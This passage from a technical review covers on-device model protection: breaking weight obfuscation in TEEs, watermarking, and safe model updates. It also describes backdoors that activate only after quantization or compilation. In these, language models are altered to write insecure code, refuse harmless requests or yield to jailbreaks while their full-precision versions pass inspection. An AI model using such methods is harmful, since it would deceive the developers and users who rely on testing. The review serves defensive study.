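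A layer with two rows of weights is enough to show how this works. Suppose the rows are (3, 4) and (2, 1), and the input is (1, 2). To get each output, the model multiplies matching numbers and adds them:

3 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 11

2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4

The TEE multiplies the first row by a secret 2 and the second by a secret 3, then swaps them. The GPU receives (6, 3) and (6, 8) and calculates 12 and 22. The TEE swaps the results back and divides by its secret numbers:

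22 / 2 = 11

12 / 3 = 4

The correction takes one division per output. A real layer may have 768 numbers in each row, so the GPU does 768 multiplications for each division in the TEE. Practical systems also hide the input and check that the GPU's results are correct.

Scaling changes a row's length but not its direction. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way because the second number in each is 4/3 of the first. This helps an attacker who can compare the scaled rows with those of a public model. Most private models start as public ones, and further training changes the directions only slightly.

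Suppose that the public model's row was (3.1, 3.9). The attacker can compare directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two rows point exactly the same way. The similarity is 0.9996 with (6, 8) and 0.907 with (6, 3), so the attacker knows which disguised row came from the public one. The public row's length then gives an estimate of the secret multiplier:

10 / 4.98 ≈ 2.01

Dividing (6, 8) by 2.01 gives almost exactly the private row. In a real model the right match is much more obvious, because rows with hundreds of numbers rarely point in similar directions by chance.

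### ArrowMatch, ArrowCloak and the attacks that followed

In *Game of Arrows*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested ArrowMatch, an attack based on this comparison, on five disguising schemes. It recovered the order of the rows with at least 99.98% accuracy. To correct the lengths, the attacker then briefly trained the copy on less than 1% as much data as the developer had used. On average, the copies were 1.67 times as accurate as those from a black-box attack, compared with 1.70 times when the weights were unprotected.

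The same paper proposes a defence, ArrowCloak, which also changes the directions. The TEE mixes the rows into one secret vector and adds a different multiple of it to each row. In the example, the secret vector could be twice the second row minus the first:

2 × (2, 1) − (3, 4) = (1, −2)

If the TEE doubles the first row and adds three times this vector, the GPU receives (9, 2), which points in quite a different direction from (3, 4). The GPU calculates 9 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 13. The TEE multiplies the secret vector by the input once, which gives −3, and uses that number to correct every row:

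(13 − 3 × (−3)) / 2 = 11

The table shows how accurate the attacker's copy was in three of the paper's tests. "Best older scheme" means the older scheme that best resisted ArrowMatch.

| Model and task | Whole model in TEE | ArrowCloak | Best older scheme | No protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, sorting images into 100 categories | 44% | 55% | 87% | 93% |
| BERT-Base, judging film reviews | 55% | 74% | 90% | 92% |
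| GPT2-XL, judging film reviews | 67% | 60% | 95% | 95% |

ArrowCloak was also 2.8 times faster on average than running the whole model in the TEE. GPT2-XL, for example, took 6.4 seconds instead of 23.3. These times come from a desktop PC with a separate graphics card and Intel's SGX, an older type of TEE, so they are weak evidence of how fast ArrowCloak would be on phones.

*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that breaks ArrowCloak's protection. ArrowCloak shifts every row along the same secret vector, which an attacker can find because the disguised rows differ from one another most in that direction. In rows of 768 numbers, ignoring that direction leaves 767 others, enough to match the rows with those of the public model. The attack recovered 99.92% to 100% of the matches. On classification tasks, the rebuilt models gave the same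 answer as the originals 94% to 99.5% of the time. The attacker needed no training data or access to the running model.

*Game of Arrows* argued that breaking ArrowCloak would be as hard as solving "learning with errors", a problem on which much modern cryptography relies. A proof would have to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve learning with errors. Liu and colleagues point out that the paper only rewrote ArrowCloak's equations to resemble that problem.

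Using more secret vectors makes the attack less effective but removes the speed advantage. With 512 vectors, the rebuilt BERT model agreed with the original only 48% of the time, no better than guessing. But for a layer of 768 rows, the TEE's correction would then need about 786,000 multiplications per input, more than the 590,000 it would need to compute the whole layer itself.

A second attack, Collapse, followed in September 2026. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that seven published schemes draw on the same four operations: reordering, scaling, changing a few weights and adding a simple mask. Six schemes use just one operation, while ArrowCloak combines three. None of the four operations hides the directions completely. Collapse removes masks like ArrowCloak's by comparing at least four disguised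 versions of the same weights. Developers planned to change the secrets regularly as a precaution, but each change gives the attacker another version to compare.

The Collapse attack also works on LoRO. *LoRO* (Xiong, 2025) reported that a protected model took 1.49 times as long as an unprotected one, compared with 112 times for running everything in the TEE. Zhou and colleagues propose a stronger scheme, but they tested it only against Collapse and don't claim that it would resist an attack designed to break it.

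All these attacks need the public model that the private one was derived from. A model trained from scratch is safer, but few app developers can afford to train one. ArrowCloak was broken about a year after publication, so disguising weights looks like a poor way to protect a valuable model for the life of a phone. In *SLIM*, Wang, Guan and colleagues similarly find that existing schemes are either secure but slow or fast but insecure.

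### Obfuscation in software

Software obfuscation needs no special hardware, so it works on nearly every device. ModelObfuscator, a tool that Huang and colleagues review, renames a model's operations, moves the weights out of the model file and adds fake layers. This slows the model by only about 1%, but it increases memory use by about 20% and adds 3 to 60 MB to the app.

Obfuscating a model stops an attacker who only unpacks the app, but one who runs the app and watches the runtime can see which operations are real and which weights they use.

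DynaMO is designed to mislead this attacker as well. It multiplies the weights of one operation by a secret number, and a later operation undoes the change. If the secret number were 2, a weight of 5 would appear as 10 even while the model was running, and the later operation would halve the result. With this method, the share of weights that an attacker could extract fell from 98.76% to 52.52%, but memory use rose by 28.1%.

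Exposing half the weights is still a large loss. The tool's paper, *DynaMO* (2024), explains how an attacker could observe the later operation, read the number it uses for the correction and recover the original weight. To make this harder, DynaMO chooses the pairs at random and hides the corrections among ordinary operations, so the attacker has to work out which operations belong together.

No obfuscation tool can fully prevent an attacker from recovering the model. The protected model has to give the same answers as the original, so all the information needed to calculate them must be available somewhere while it runs. If that information is in ordinary memory, a patient attacker can find it. Even CustomDLCoder, which turns the model into program code and removes the model file, leaves the code and its weights on the phone.

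NNSplitter changes 0.002% of a model's weights and stores the corrections in trusted hardware. Without the corrections, the model's accuracy drops to 10%. This protection uses very little memory, but it leaves nearly all the other weights readable. Zhou and colleagues include NNSplitter among the schemes with this weakness, because an attacker can compare the file with a public model, find the weights that look wrong and retrain them.

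Obfuscation is worth using when a model is cheap or changes often, because it makes automated copying of models from thousands of apps much harder. It is unlikely to stop a competitor who wants one particular model.

### Watermarks as proof of ownership

A watermark is a hidden pattern of behaviour that helps an owner prove that someone else's model is a copy. The owner changes some of the weights so that the model gives unusual answers to a few secret inputs and normal answers to everything else. The owner can then try the secret inputs on a competitor's app without inspecting the model inside. If the app gives the same unusual answers, it probably contains the stolen model.

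Huang and colleagues describe THEMIS, a tool that adds watermarks to finished mobile models. Mobile formats don't support further training, so THEMIS builds an editable version of the model and calculates the new weights directly. It worked on 327 of 403 Google Play apps (81%). Most failures involved apps that resisted modification or decrypted their models in an unknown way. The marked models gave the expected response to more than 80% of the secret inputs. Without labelled data, however, watermarking could reduce accuracy on normal inputs by up to 12.76%, which would be hard to accept in a medical app.

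Suppose that a model sorts images into ten categories, that the owner has 20 secret inputs, and that an unrelated model has a 10% chance of matching each expected answer. The number of matches determines how strong the evidence is:

| Matches out of 20 | Chance that an unrelated model does at least as well |
|---|---|
| 16 | About 3 in 10 trillion |
| 8 | About 1 in 2,400 |
| 5 | About 1 in 23 |

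A thief can weaken the watermark evidence by converting the model to another format. Conversion can leave normal answers almost unchanged but disturb the watermark's unusual answers, which depend on small changes to particular weights. The thief's app can also alter inputs before they reach the model, or show only a category when the watermark depends on exact confidence scores. Huang and colleagues consider this fragility an unsolved problem.

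The table suggests that a watermark can lose half its responses and still be useful evidence against a single suspect app. Eight matches would be less convincing if the owner had tested thousands of apps, because a few would reach that number by chance.

If THEMIS can watermark models taken from published apps, a thief could use it to add a second watermark to a stolen model and claim to own it. The real owner would then need dated evidence, such as a copy of the original watermark deposited with a third party before release.

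### What developers can use on each platform

Ordinary app developers can't use most of these hardware designs, because the device maker or its TEE supplier decides which programs may run in a phone's TrustZone. This restriction is sensible, since TrustZone also protects payment keys and fingerprints, but the skin app's developer would need an agreement with every phone brand. TZ-LLM would require the same agreements, as well as changes to the operating system and the NPU driver.

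Protected virtual machines, which pKVM provides on newer Android phones, can use much more memory than a traditional TEE. Google can use pKVM for its own AI features, but Android generally lets only system software and preinstalled apps use it. Protected virtual machines also don't normally have access to the NPU, so ASGARD had to add that access.

Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) protects whole virtual machines in hardware and might eventually remove some of these limits. In late 2025, Wang and colleagues, who built TZ-LLM, wrote that mobile devices did not yet have such hardware. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) found that limited availability and the difficulty of securing accelerators were holding back CCA and similar designs.

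Apple's Secure Enclave is a separate processor that protects keys and biometric data. Apps can create and use certain keys in it but can't run a model there. Apple also lets developers encrypt Core ML models and manages the keys, but the phone decrypts the model into ordinary memory before running it.

Windows is more open and lets developers create VBS enclaves, areas of memory that the Windows hypervisor keeps separate from the rest of the system. Code in an enclave runs on the main processor without direct access to the GPU or NPU, so an enclave suits a small classifier better than a language model. Intel's SGX is no longer a realistic option for new laptops because Intel dropped it from consumer processors several years ago.

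The usual position in 2026 is as follows, although some makers give selected partners more access:

| Platform | Can an ordinary developer run a model in isolation? | Can that model use the NPU? | What apps use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android, TrustZone | No, the device maker or TEE supplier must approve the code | Only in research systems | Encrypted model with a hardware-protected key, obfuscation |
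| Android, pKVM | Generally no, only system and preinstalled apps | Not normally | As above |
| iPhone and iPad | No | No | Core ML encryption |
| Windows 11 PC | Yes, in a VBS enclave on recent versions | No | Encrypted model, obfuscation |
| Embedded Linux device | Yes, if the developer controls the firmware and the chip supports it | Only with special driver work | Encrypted storage, checks at startup |
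| Arm CCA | Not on ordinary phones | Depends on future chips | The options for the phone's operating system |

A hardware-protected key stops an attacker from decrypting a model file on another computer, but not from copying the decrypted model from memory. Developers who need more protection can keep the valuable part of the model on a server, but the app then needs a network connection and gives users less privacy. Others can use a built-in model such as Gemini Nano, so that their app contains no weights of its own to protect.

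Huang and colleagues conclude that wider use of TEEs would require model formats, runtimes, operator libraries and accelerators to support isolation together. Until then, a developer who releases the skin app on every platform may have an enclave on Windows, simple encryption on iPhones and only obfuscation on older Android phones, so a thief can attack whichever version is easiest to break.

### Flaws in TEEs and how makers patch them

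TEEs also have security flaws. In 2022, researchers at Tel Aviv University showed how an attacker who controlled Android could recover keys that Samsung's TEE was supposed to protect. The flaws affected about 100 million Galaxy phones, and Samsung had fixed them in 2021. An app that encrypts its model with a hardware-protected key relies on the TEE, so a flaw there can expose the model even if the app's developer made no mistake.

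Fixes for TrustZone software and pKVM normally arrive in the device maker's firmware, by the same slow route as driver fixes. Installing them isn't always enough when the attacker owns the phone. The old TEE software still has a valid signature from the maker, so the owner may be able to reinstall it and exploit the known flaw. A phone can prevent this by storing the lowest acceptable version number in hardware and refusing anything older, but the maker has to raise that number after each serious fix. Some makers hesitate to do so because it also prevents customers from returning to an earlier version when an update causes problems.

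Moving a model into the TEE adds code that needs patches too. TZ-LLM runs llama.cpp inside the TEE, and llama.cpp has had a series of memory flaws. TZ-LLM limits the damage by preventing the model's program from accessing the memory of other protected programs, such as payment programs. But an attacker who exploited the runtime could still take the weights. If the runtime came with the firmware, a fix that an app developer could have released in days might take months.

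TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory, so somebody with the right equipment may be able to read the weights from a phone's memory chips. TZ-LLM isn't designed to stop such physical attacks, and Wang and colleagues expect future chips with encrypted memory to prevent them. An update can't add that protection to phones already on sale.

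## How conversion to different hardware changes a model's behaviour and security

The developer of the skin cancer app trains one classifier but may ship dozens of variants. The variants give the same diagnosis for most photos but can differ on difficult ones. An attacker can also build a model that behaves normally until somebody converts it for a phone. A developer who tests only the original model could miss both problems.

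### From one trained model to many variants

Most developers train a model in a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow and keep its weights at full precision, usually 16 or 32 bits each. They then export it to a particular runtime's format. If the runtime doesn't support one of the model's operations, the converter has to build a substitute from other operations, and the substitute may give slightly different results.

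The next step, quantization, often shrinks the activations (the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer) as well as the weights. To choose a scale for the activations, the converter runs sample inputs through the model, which is called calibration. The choice of samples can affect the quantized model's accuracy. In *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021) quantized the same image classifier using different sets of 100 calibration images. Its accuracy was 92.7% with images that resembled its training data and 90.9% with images of German traffic signs.

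A compiler then turns the model into code for a particular chip. To save time, it merges neighbouring operations and reorders calculations. For example, it might replace (0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1 with 0.1x + 0.2. The two are equal on paper, but a computer rounds after each operation, so the order can matter. On a computer that keeps only three digits, adding two small numbers to 100 gives different results depending on the order:

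(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101

*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared image classifiers before and after compilation with three common compilers. The outputs differed by less than a millionth, and the predictions for 100 randomly chosen test images did not change.

Finally, the runtime assigns each operation to a processor. According to Huang and colleagues, the choice depends on which operations each processor supports, the available memory and the runtime's own rules. The same file can therefore run differently on two phones, or on one phone before and after a driver update.

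| Step | What changes | Why the outputs can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Export | File format and some operations | A substitute operation may not match the original exactly |
| Quantization | Bits per weight and activation | Rounding changes the weights, and calibration data affects the scale |
| Compilation | Order and grouping of calculations | Rounding happens at different points |
| Assignment | Processor that runs each operation | Processors may use different number formats |

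The Android and iOS versions of an app don't always start from the same model. Hu and colleagues found that apps regularly used different models and runtimes on the two platforms, partly for compatibility.

### What rounding does to a weight

If a quantized format can store only multiples of 0.1, a weight of 0.449 becomes 0.4 and a weight of 0.451 becomes 0.5. The gap between them grows from 0.002 to 0.1. A model has millions of weights, and the rounding errors usually cancel out enough that its accuracy stays about the same.

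Quantization rounds a model's weights, so many different full-precision models can become the same quantized model. When rounding to the nearest 0.1, for example, every weight between 0.45 and 0.55 becomes 0.5. An attacker can start with a harmful quantized model and look for a full-precision model that behaves well but rounds to the harmful one.

For example, suppose that a trigger in a photo sets ten of a model's inputs to 1, that each has a weight of 0.46, and that the model gives the attacker's answer if the total exceeds 4.8:

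10 × 0.46 = 4.6

10 × 0.5 = 5.0

The trigger does nothing in the full-precision model, but it works after quantization because all ten weights round upwards.

### Backdoors that quantization activates

Ma and colleagues carried out this attack on image classifiers. They first trained a model with an ordinary backdoor, which made it give a chosen answer whenever a small white square appeared in the corner of a picture. They then retrained the full-precision model to ignore the square, while keeping each weight within the range that rounds to the same 8-bit value as before. The backdoor disappeared from the full-precision model but remained in the quantized one.

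The researchers tested three model designs on three sets of images, using the standard converter for TensorFlow Lite (now LiteRT). The square produced the attacker's answer at most 1.04% of the time before quantization and 98.8% to 100% of the time afterwards. Accuracy on normal pictures hardly changed. The attack also succeeded 99.5% of the time in PyTorch Mobile's formats for both PC and Arm processors.

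Four backdoor detectors missed the attack in the full-precision models, and two of them also missed it in the quantized models, partly because they were designed for full-precision numbers. A third, Neural Cleanse, flagged only four of the nine quantized models. Ma and colleagues reported the attack to Google, and the TensorFlow Lite team confirmed that adjusting its software would not prevent the attack, because the weakness comes from this kind of quantization in general.

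In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) extended the attack to language models. They trained models to write insecure code, refuse harmless requests or mention McDonald's in their answers. They then removed the behaviour from the full-precision versions without changing how the weights would round, so the quantized versions kept it. One altered model could target an 8-bit format and two 4-bit formats at once.

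The GGUF format, which llama.cpp uses, seemed harder to attack. Its popular "k-quant" methods search for the best scale for each small group of weights, so an attacker can't easily calculate the exact range that rounds to a given value. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) found a way around this in *Mind the Gap*. They quantized the harmful model, then allowed most weights to move only towards their rounded values. If 0.47 had been rounded to 0.5, for example, the weight could move anywhere between the two. This usually kept the quantized model close enough to the original harmful one for the attack to work.

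The table shows results from both language-model studies. The Llama model targeted nine GGUF formats at once, from 2 to 6 bits, and the others targeted the three simpler formats.

| Model | What the researchers measured | Original | Altered, full precision | Altered, quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder 3B | Code without detected flaws | 70.5% | 82.6% | 2.8–7.2% |
| Phi-2 | Code without detected flaws | 78.2% | 98.0% | 17.9–22.2% |
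| Gemma 2B | Answers that mention McDonald's | 0% | 0.1% | 65.9–74.7% |
| Gemma 2B | Refusals of harmless requests | 0.2% | 0.7% | 25.9–39.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Code without detected flaws | 71.5% | 100% | 11.3–44.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.9% | 23.9–85.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusals of harmless requests | 0.7% | 1.6% | 21.1–31.7% |

For code, the altered models looked safer than the originals at full precision, so a developer comparing published scores might even prefer them.

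The GGUF study also tested an attack on the safety training of four small chat models. At full precision, between 0% and 15% of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) worked on the altered models. In a 4-bit format, at least 92% worked on three of them and 75% on the fourth.

The attack worked better on some formats than others. When Egashira and colleagues applied the GGUF method to a small Qwen model, the 4-bit GGUF variant mentioned McDonald's in 40.2% of its answers. With two other 4-bit methods, HQQ and GPTQ, the figure was about 1%. The insecure-code attack still worked on both, though less well on GPTQ. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) describes a newer way to train such models for 8-bit and 4-bit formats, so higher rates than those in the table may be possible.

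All these attacks require the victim to use a full-precision model that the attacker has altered. A developer who trains the skin app's classifier from trustworthy code and data therefore faces little risk. The risk is greater for people who download models from strangers. Volunteers often convert popular models to GGUF and share the results, so an honest volunteer could publish a harmful variant without knowing it.

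### Adding noise before quantization

A fairly simple defence is to add small random numbers to the weights before quantizing them. In Ma and colleagues' tests, this changed 8-bit weights slightly, for example from 54 to 53 or 55, which was enough to disrupt the backdoor with little effect on normal answers.

In the 2024 language-model study, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 raised the share of secure code that the 8-bit Phi-2 model wrote from 18.5% to 97.5%, without lowering the model's score on a coding test. Ten times as much noise reduced that score from 43.6% to 13.8%.

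The right amount of noise differs between models. For Llama 3.1 8B, 0.0001 was enough, and 0.001 did noticeable damage. Ma and colleagues also found that increasing the noise could bring back the backdoor, because the noise undid some of the retraining that had hidden it. A developer therefore has to test the quantized model after adding noise.

### Backdoors that compilation activates

Differences of less than a millionth look harmless, but Chen and colleagues found a way to amplify them. Many models contain a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Suppose that, when a photo contains the trigger, a value inside the model is 0.9999998 before compilation and 1.0000002 afterwards. The attacker adds a step that subtracts 1:

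0.9999998 − 1 = −0.0000002, which becomes 0

1.0000002 − 1 = 0.0000002, which stays positive

The attacker then trains the later layers to give a chosen answer when such values are positive. The compiler is genuine and works as intended.

Chen and colleagues tested six image classifiers with three compilers, including ONNX Runtime, on an Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU. Before compilation, the backdoor trigger produced the answer the attacker wanted about as often as would be expected by chance. After compilation, it did so 96.6% to 100% of the time, while the compiled and original models agreed on at least 99.9% of normal images. Four backdoor detectors gave the original models much the same scores as clean models.

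In one experiment, a backdoor targeted a single combination of compiler and processor. The trigger worked 99.8% of the time there and at chance level, about 11%, in the other five combinations. Testing only those five would not have revealed the attack. Other backdoors worked in combinations that the attacker hadn't prepared for, so an attacker doesn't always need to know which compiler the victim will use.

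Training the model a little further before compilation reduced the attack's success rate from about 100% to between 5% and 24% in three tests, but these rates were still higher than those for clean models. The experiments used server and workstation hardware, so success rates on phone chips could differ.

Chen and colleagues also looked for natural triggers in 100 of the most downloaded image models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. In 31 of them, they found patterns that made the compiled model give a different answer from the original. The researchers searched for inputs on which the model's top two answers were almost tied, so that a tiny difference could reverse their order, and the patterns were quite large. This makes the patterns less alarming than hidden backdoors and closer to ordinary adversarial examples.

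### Differences between phones without an attacker

In ordinary use, the camera can affect a model's predictions more than the chip it runs on. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) photographed the same objects on a screen with five mounted phones, then ran one classifier on all the photos. Its accuracy was similar for every phone, between 59% and 64%, but for 14% to 17% of the images it was right about at least one phone's photo and wrong about another's.

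To find the cause, the researchers saved the same raw photos in four file formats, and 9.7% of the photos produced conflicting results. They also developed the raw photos with two programs, to imitate the image processing in different phones, and 14.1% produced conflicting results.

The researchers also sent identical image files to five other phones and ran the model on each. Only 0.64% of the results conflicted. The cause seemed to be how the phones decoded JPEG files, because the conflicts disappeared with PNG files.

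These results are from 2020 and involve one model with the same weights on every phone, so they provide little evidence about today's NPUs or about phones that use different quantized variants. But they suggest that two people who photograph the same mole with different phones could get different diagnoses, even if the app runs the same model on both.

Training can make a model's results more consistent across phones. When Cidon and colleagues trained the model on Samsung photos alone, its results for Samsung and iPhone photos conflicted in 7.2% of cases. They reduced this to 4.2% by adding ten iPhone photos for each type of object and rewarding the model for treating the two phones' photos alike.

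### How quantization affects refusals and robustness

Chat models learn during training to refuse dangerous requests, and quantization can change how often they do so. Recent studies disagree about the direction.

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) compared 4-bit variants of three small models with their 16-bit originals. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of harmless requests that each model refused.

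| Model | Plain harmless requests | Harmless requests written like jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −6.4 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.4 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.2 | −8.6 |

The 4-bit Llama model also complied with fewer real jailbreaks, but it refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it may only have become more sensitive to that style. The 6.4-point fall for Qwen2.5 could be due to chance.

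Across the formats in the study, refusals didn't change in line with the number of bits or the general loss of quality, so a developer can't assume that a variant with good quality scores has kept its safety behaviour.

*Jagged Robustness* (2026) found that 4-bit quantization made the model give deceptive answers and comply with unsafe requests more often. The model still followed ordinary instructions well, so a general test of usefulness would not have revealed the change.

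The results in *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) don't support its claim that quantization effectively disables safety guardrails. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused every harmful prompt before and after 4-bit quantization. Refusals rose from 90% to 100% for Granite 4.1 3B and from 20% to 30% for Phi-3.5-mini. These rates are all multiples of ten, which suggests a very small test, so the increases may mean little. Refusal rates differed far more between models than they changed with quantization for any of these three.

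Earlier findings were also mixed. *Silent Alarm* (2026) reports that quantization generally weakens safety, but cites a 2024 study in which moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or improved trustworthiness.

Quantization with no malicious intent seems to change refusal rates by a few percentage points in either direction, at least in small models. A deliberate attack can change them much more, as the GGUF jailbreak results show. Even a few points matter for a model on millions of phones, and the only reliable way to measure the change is to test the quantized model itself.

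Deng and colleagues found that quantized models have a small advantage against deceptive images, but this offers limited protection because an attacker can prepare an image on a full-precision variant and then try it on the quantized one.

### Attacks that drain power on some chips

An attack that reduces the number of zeros in a model's calculations can greatly increase power use, but only on chips that skip zeros.

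Suppose that a layer has 1,000 activations and that 700 of them are normally zero. A chip that skips zeros processes the other 300. If an attack reduces the zeros to 300, the chip has to process 700 activations:

700 / 300 ≈ 2.3

The layer now takes about 2.3 times as much work on that chip. A chip that doesn't skip zeros processes all 1,000 activations in both cases, so the attack has no effect on it.

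An attacker can poison the training data, which affects every input, or design individual inputs that activate as much of the model as possible. Huang and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers poisoned models and ran them continuously on mobile processors. The models used more energy and took longer to answer, but were just as accurate.

An accuracy test would therefore miss this attack, and so would an energy test on the wrong chip. Quantization can also change the result, because it rounds some small activations to zero. Users of the skin app would hardly notice the attack because the app runs for only a moment at a time, but a battery-powered camera that analyses video all day could run out of power much sooner.

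### How many variants to test

Suppose that a developer supports five chips, offers the model at three levels of precision, and has two runtime versions in use:

5 × 3 × 2 = 30

Ma and colleagues point out that inspecting every quantized version multiplies the work by the number of versions, which is one reason developers prefer to inspect only the original. Testing a sample takes less work, but its usefulness depends on how many variants share the problem. The table shows the chance that a random sample of six variants includes at least one faulty variant.

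| Where the fault occurs | Faulty variants | Chance that a sample of six includes one |
|---|---|---|
| At one level of precision | 10 | 93% |
| On one chip | 6 | 77% |
| On one chip at one level of precision | 2 | 37% |
| In a single variant | 1 | 20% |

A carefully chosen sample of 15 variants does better, because it can include every chip at every level of precision and both runtime versions for each chip. This covers the first three kinds of fault in the table, but a fault that affects only one variant still has a 50% chance of going undetected. An attacker can create this kind of fault on purpose, as Chen and colleagues showed with a backdoor aimed at one compiler and processor.

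Testing every variant is often practical if a computer can run and score the tests. At the speeds Google gives for Gemma 4 E2B on the CPU, a safety test with 1,000 prompts and 200-token answers would take about 71 minutes on a Galaxy S26 Ultra and about seven hours on a Raspberry Pi 5. With one device of each kind, six variants would take about seven hours on the phone and 42 hours on the Pi. It makes sense to run automated tests like these on all 30 variants and to test only a sample when the work is expensive, such as having specialists look for new jailbreaks.

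The developer should test the exact file they will ship, on the real device, and compare the variants' answers one by one. Two variants can each be 90% accurate on 1,000 photos and still disagree on 200 of them, if they make their 100 mistakes on different photos. For the skin app, the developer should look especially closely at photos that one variant classifies as melanoma and another as harmless.

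Even a full set of ordinary tests can't rule out a backdoor. Run after quantization, such tests would expose the altered language models, which misbehave in response to normal requests, but not the altered image classifiers, which misbehave only when a picture contains a trigger the developer doesn't know about. For the classifiers, it is more useful to get the original model from a trustworthy source and to run backdoor detectors on the quantized variants as well.

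The total of 30 also leaves out drivers, which can change how a phone runs the same model file. If two driver versions are in use for each chip, there are 60 combinations to test. The developer doesn't control when phones receive new drivers, so some combinations may appear only after the model has shipped.

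## Updating models in the field and withholding them from unpatched devices

Companies usually deliver a model separately from the driver that runs it, so a phone can receive a new model while its driver is still vulnerable, or keep running a faulty model after the phone is fully patched. Developers need a safe way to replace models on devices people already own, and they have to decide whether to send a valuable model to a device that lacks security fixes.

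### Who controls each delivery channel

If the skin cancer app includes its classifier in the app package, every new model requires a new version of the app. App stores install an update only if its version number is higher, so a developer who wants to bring back an old model has to publish it in a new version with a higher number. The developer can't force anyone to update, but can make old versions of the app stop working until the user updates them.

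An app can also download models from the developer's own server. This is the fastest channel, because the developer can offer a new file or withdraw a bad one within minutes. But the developer has to write the signature and version checks that a store would otherwise provide.

Google's *Play for On-device AI (beta)* describes a service between these two. Developers put their models in "AI packs", which Google Play delivers either with the app, just after the app is installed, or when the app requests them. Play can send phones different variants depending on their memory, device model, chip or system features, but security patch level is not a listed option. The packs update with the app, although Play downloads only the parts that have changed.

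Large models may exceed Google Play's limits of 1.5 GB per pack and 4 GB for the whole app. A developer who tried to ship the E2B version of Gemma in a pack got an error because the pack was too big, according to *Delivering Large LLMs via Google Play AI Pack* (2026). Downloads of more than 200 MB also wait for Wi-Fi unless the owner agrees to use mobile data, which can delay an urgent fix.

Google controls updates to Gemini Nano through AICore, so app developers don't have to deliver the model themselves. According to Google's *Gemini Nano*, AICore has no direct internet access and downloads models through a separate open-source app, Private Compute Services.

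Apple updates its built-in language model through system updates, though not every update includes a new model. An iPhone must contact Apple's servers to complete an update, and Apple's *Secure software updates* explains that the company can stop signing old system versions with known flaws. After that, owners can't normally reinstall the old system or the model that came with it.

Microsoft delivers its models as Windows components. Notebookcheck's *Windows 11 ships nine AI components, you can delete one* reports that Microsoft's list of updates had 62 entries for Phi Silica by August 2026, and that the image generator was the only component owners could remove. The Phi Silica update in Microsoft's *KB5124880* (2026) installs automatically on PCs with Intel chips, but only if they already have the latest cumulative Windows update. A PC that falls behind on security fixes therefore stops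 getting new models but keeps the old one.

Windows also has execution providers, which connect the shared ONNX Runtime to a particular chip. Microsoft updates them through optional preview releases, and an app cannot install a newer one itself. Downloads fail if the owner has paused Windows updates, and Microsoft warns that company policies can also block them.

| Channel | Who issues the update | What can delay it | Who can bring back the old model |
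|---|---|---|---|
| App package or AI pack | App developer, through the store | Owner has turned off updates or has no Wi-Fi | Developer, by publishing it as a new version |
| App's own download | App developer | Device is offline or the owner doesn't open the app | Developer, almost immediately |
| AICore | Google | Device is offline | The phone, automatically, for up to three days, and later Google |
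| Apple system update | Apple | Owner postpones it | Owner, but only while Apple still signs the old system |
| Windows component | Microsoft | Paused updates, company policy or a missing Windows update | Microsoft, by releasing a replacement |

### A safe update, step by step

Suppose that the skin app downloads its own models and that the developer wants to replace version 7 with version 8. A safe update works like this:

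1. The developer writes a manifest, a short file that lists the new model's version, size, hash and compatible devices. The developer signs the manifest with a private key, ideally on a computer with no network connection.
2. The developer offers the update to a small share of devices first and watches for problems before offering it to the rest.
3. The app checks the manifest's signature, downloads the model and compares the model's hash with the one in the manifest. It does this before the runtime opens the file, because a malicious file can attack the runtime while it loads.
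4. The app compares the version number with the lowest one it accepts. Without this check, an attacker could send version 5, which has a known flaw but also a genuine signature.
5. The app saves version 8 in a second storage slot and leaves version 7 alone, so a power cut can't leave the phone without a working model.
6. The app runs a health check on version 8. It might classify 20 stored photos, compare the answers with the expected ones, and measure speed and memory use.
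7. If version 8 passes, the app switches to it and later deletes version 7. If version 7 had a security flaw, the app also raises its lowest accepted version to 8.

How far the signature can be trusted depends on how well the private key is protected. Rapid7's *Leaked Android Platform Certificates Create Risks for Users* (2022) reports that somebody signed malware with ten Android platform certificates. Device makers use these certificates to sign the core of the operating system, so the malware could run with system privileges.

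The app can store its lowest accepted model version in an ordinary file if the attacker targets only the download server, but a person with full control of the phone can edit that file. A counter in secure hardware is much harder to reset. Operating systems can use such counters, but most apps can't.

With a second slot, a phone needs 5.16 GB during the update for a 2.58 GB model such as Gemma 4 E2B. Many cameras don't have that much storage, so their makers can keep a smaller backup model in the second slot instead.

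Blocking old versions of a model can make it harder to recover from a bad update. If version 8 crashes on some phones, going back to version 7 is harmless when version 7 was only less accurate. But if version 7 had a security flaw, going back exposes the user again, and the developer may do better to switch the feature off until version 9 is ready. The same problem affects drivers. *New Windows Update May Undo Bad Driver Updates on Its Own* (Shein, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Microsoft was testing a way to return PCs remotely to an earlier driver when a new one causes trouble. The earlier driver may be more stable but could lack a security fix.

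A staged release needs enough devices of each kind. Suppose that a million phones run the skin app, that 2,000 of them use one particular variant, and that the new version of this variant fails on one phone in 50. If the developer starts with a random 1% of all phones, about 20 will have the variant. The chance that at least one of them fails is:

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

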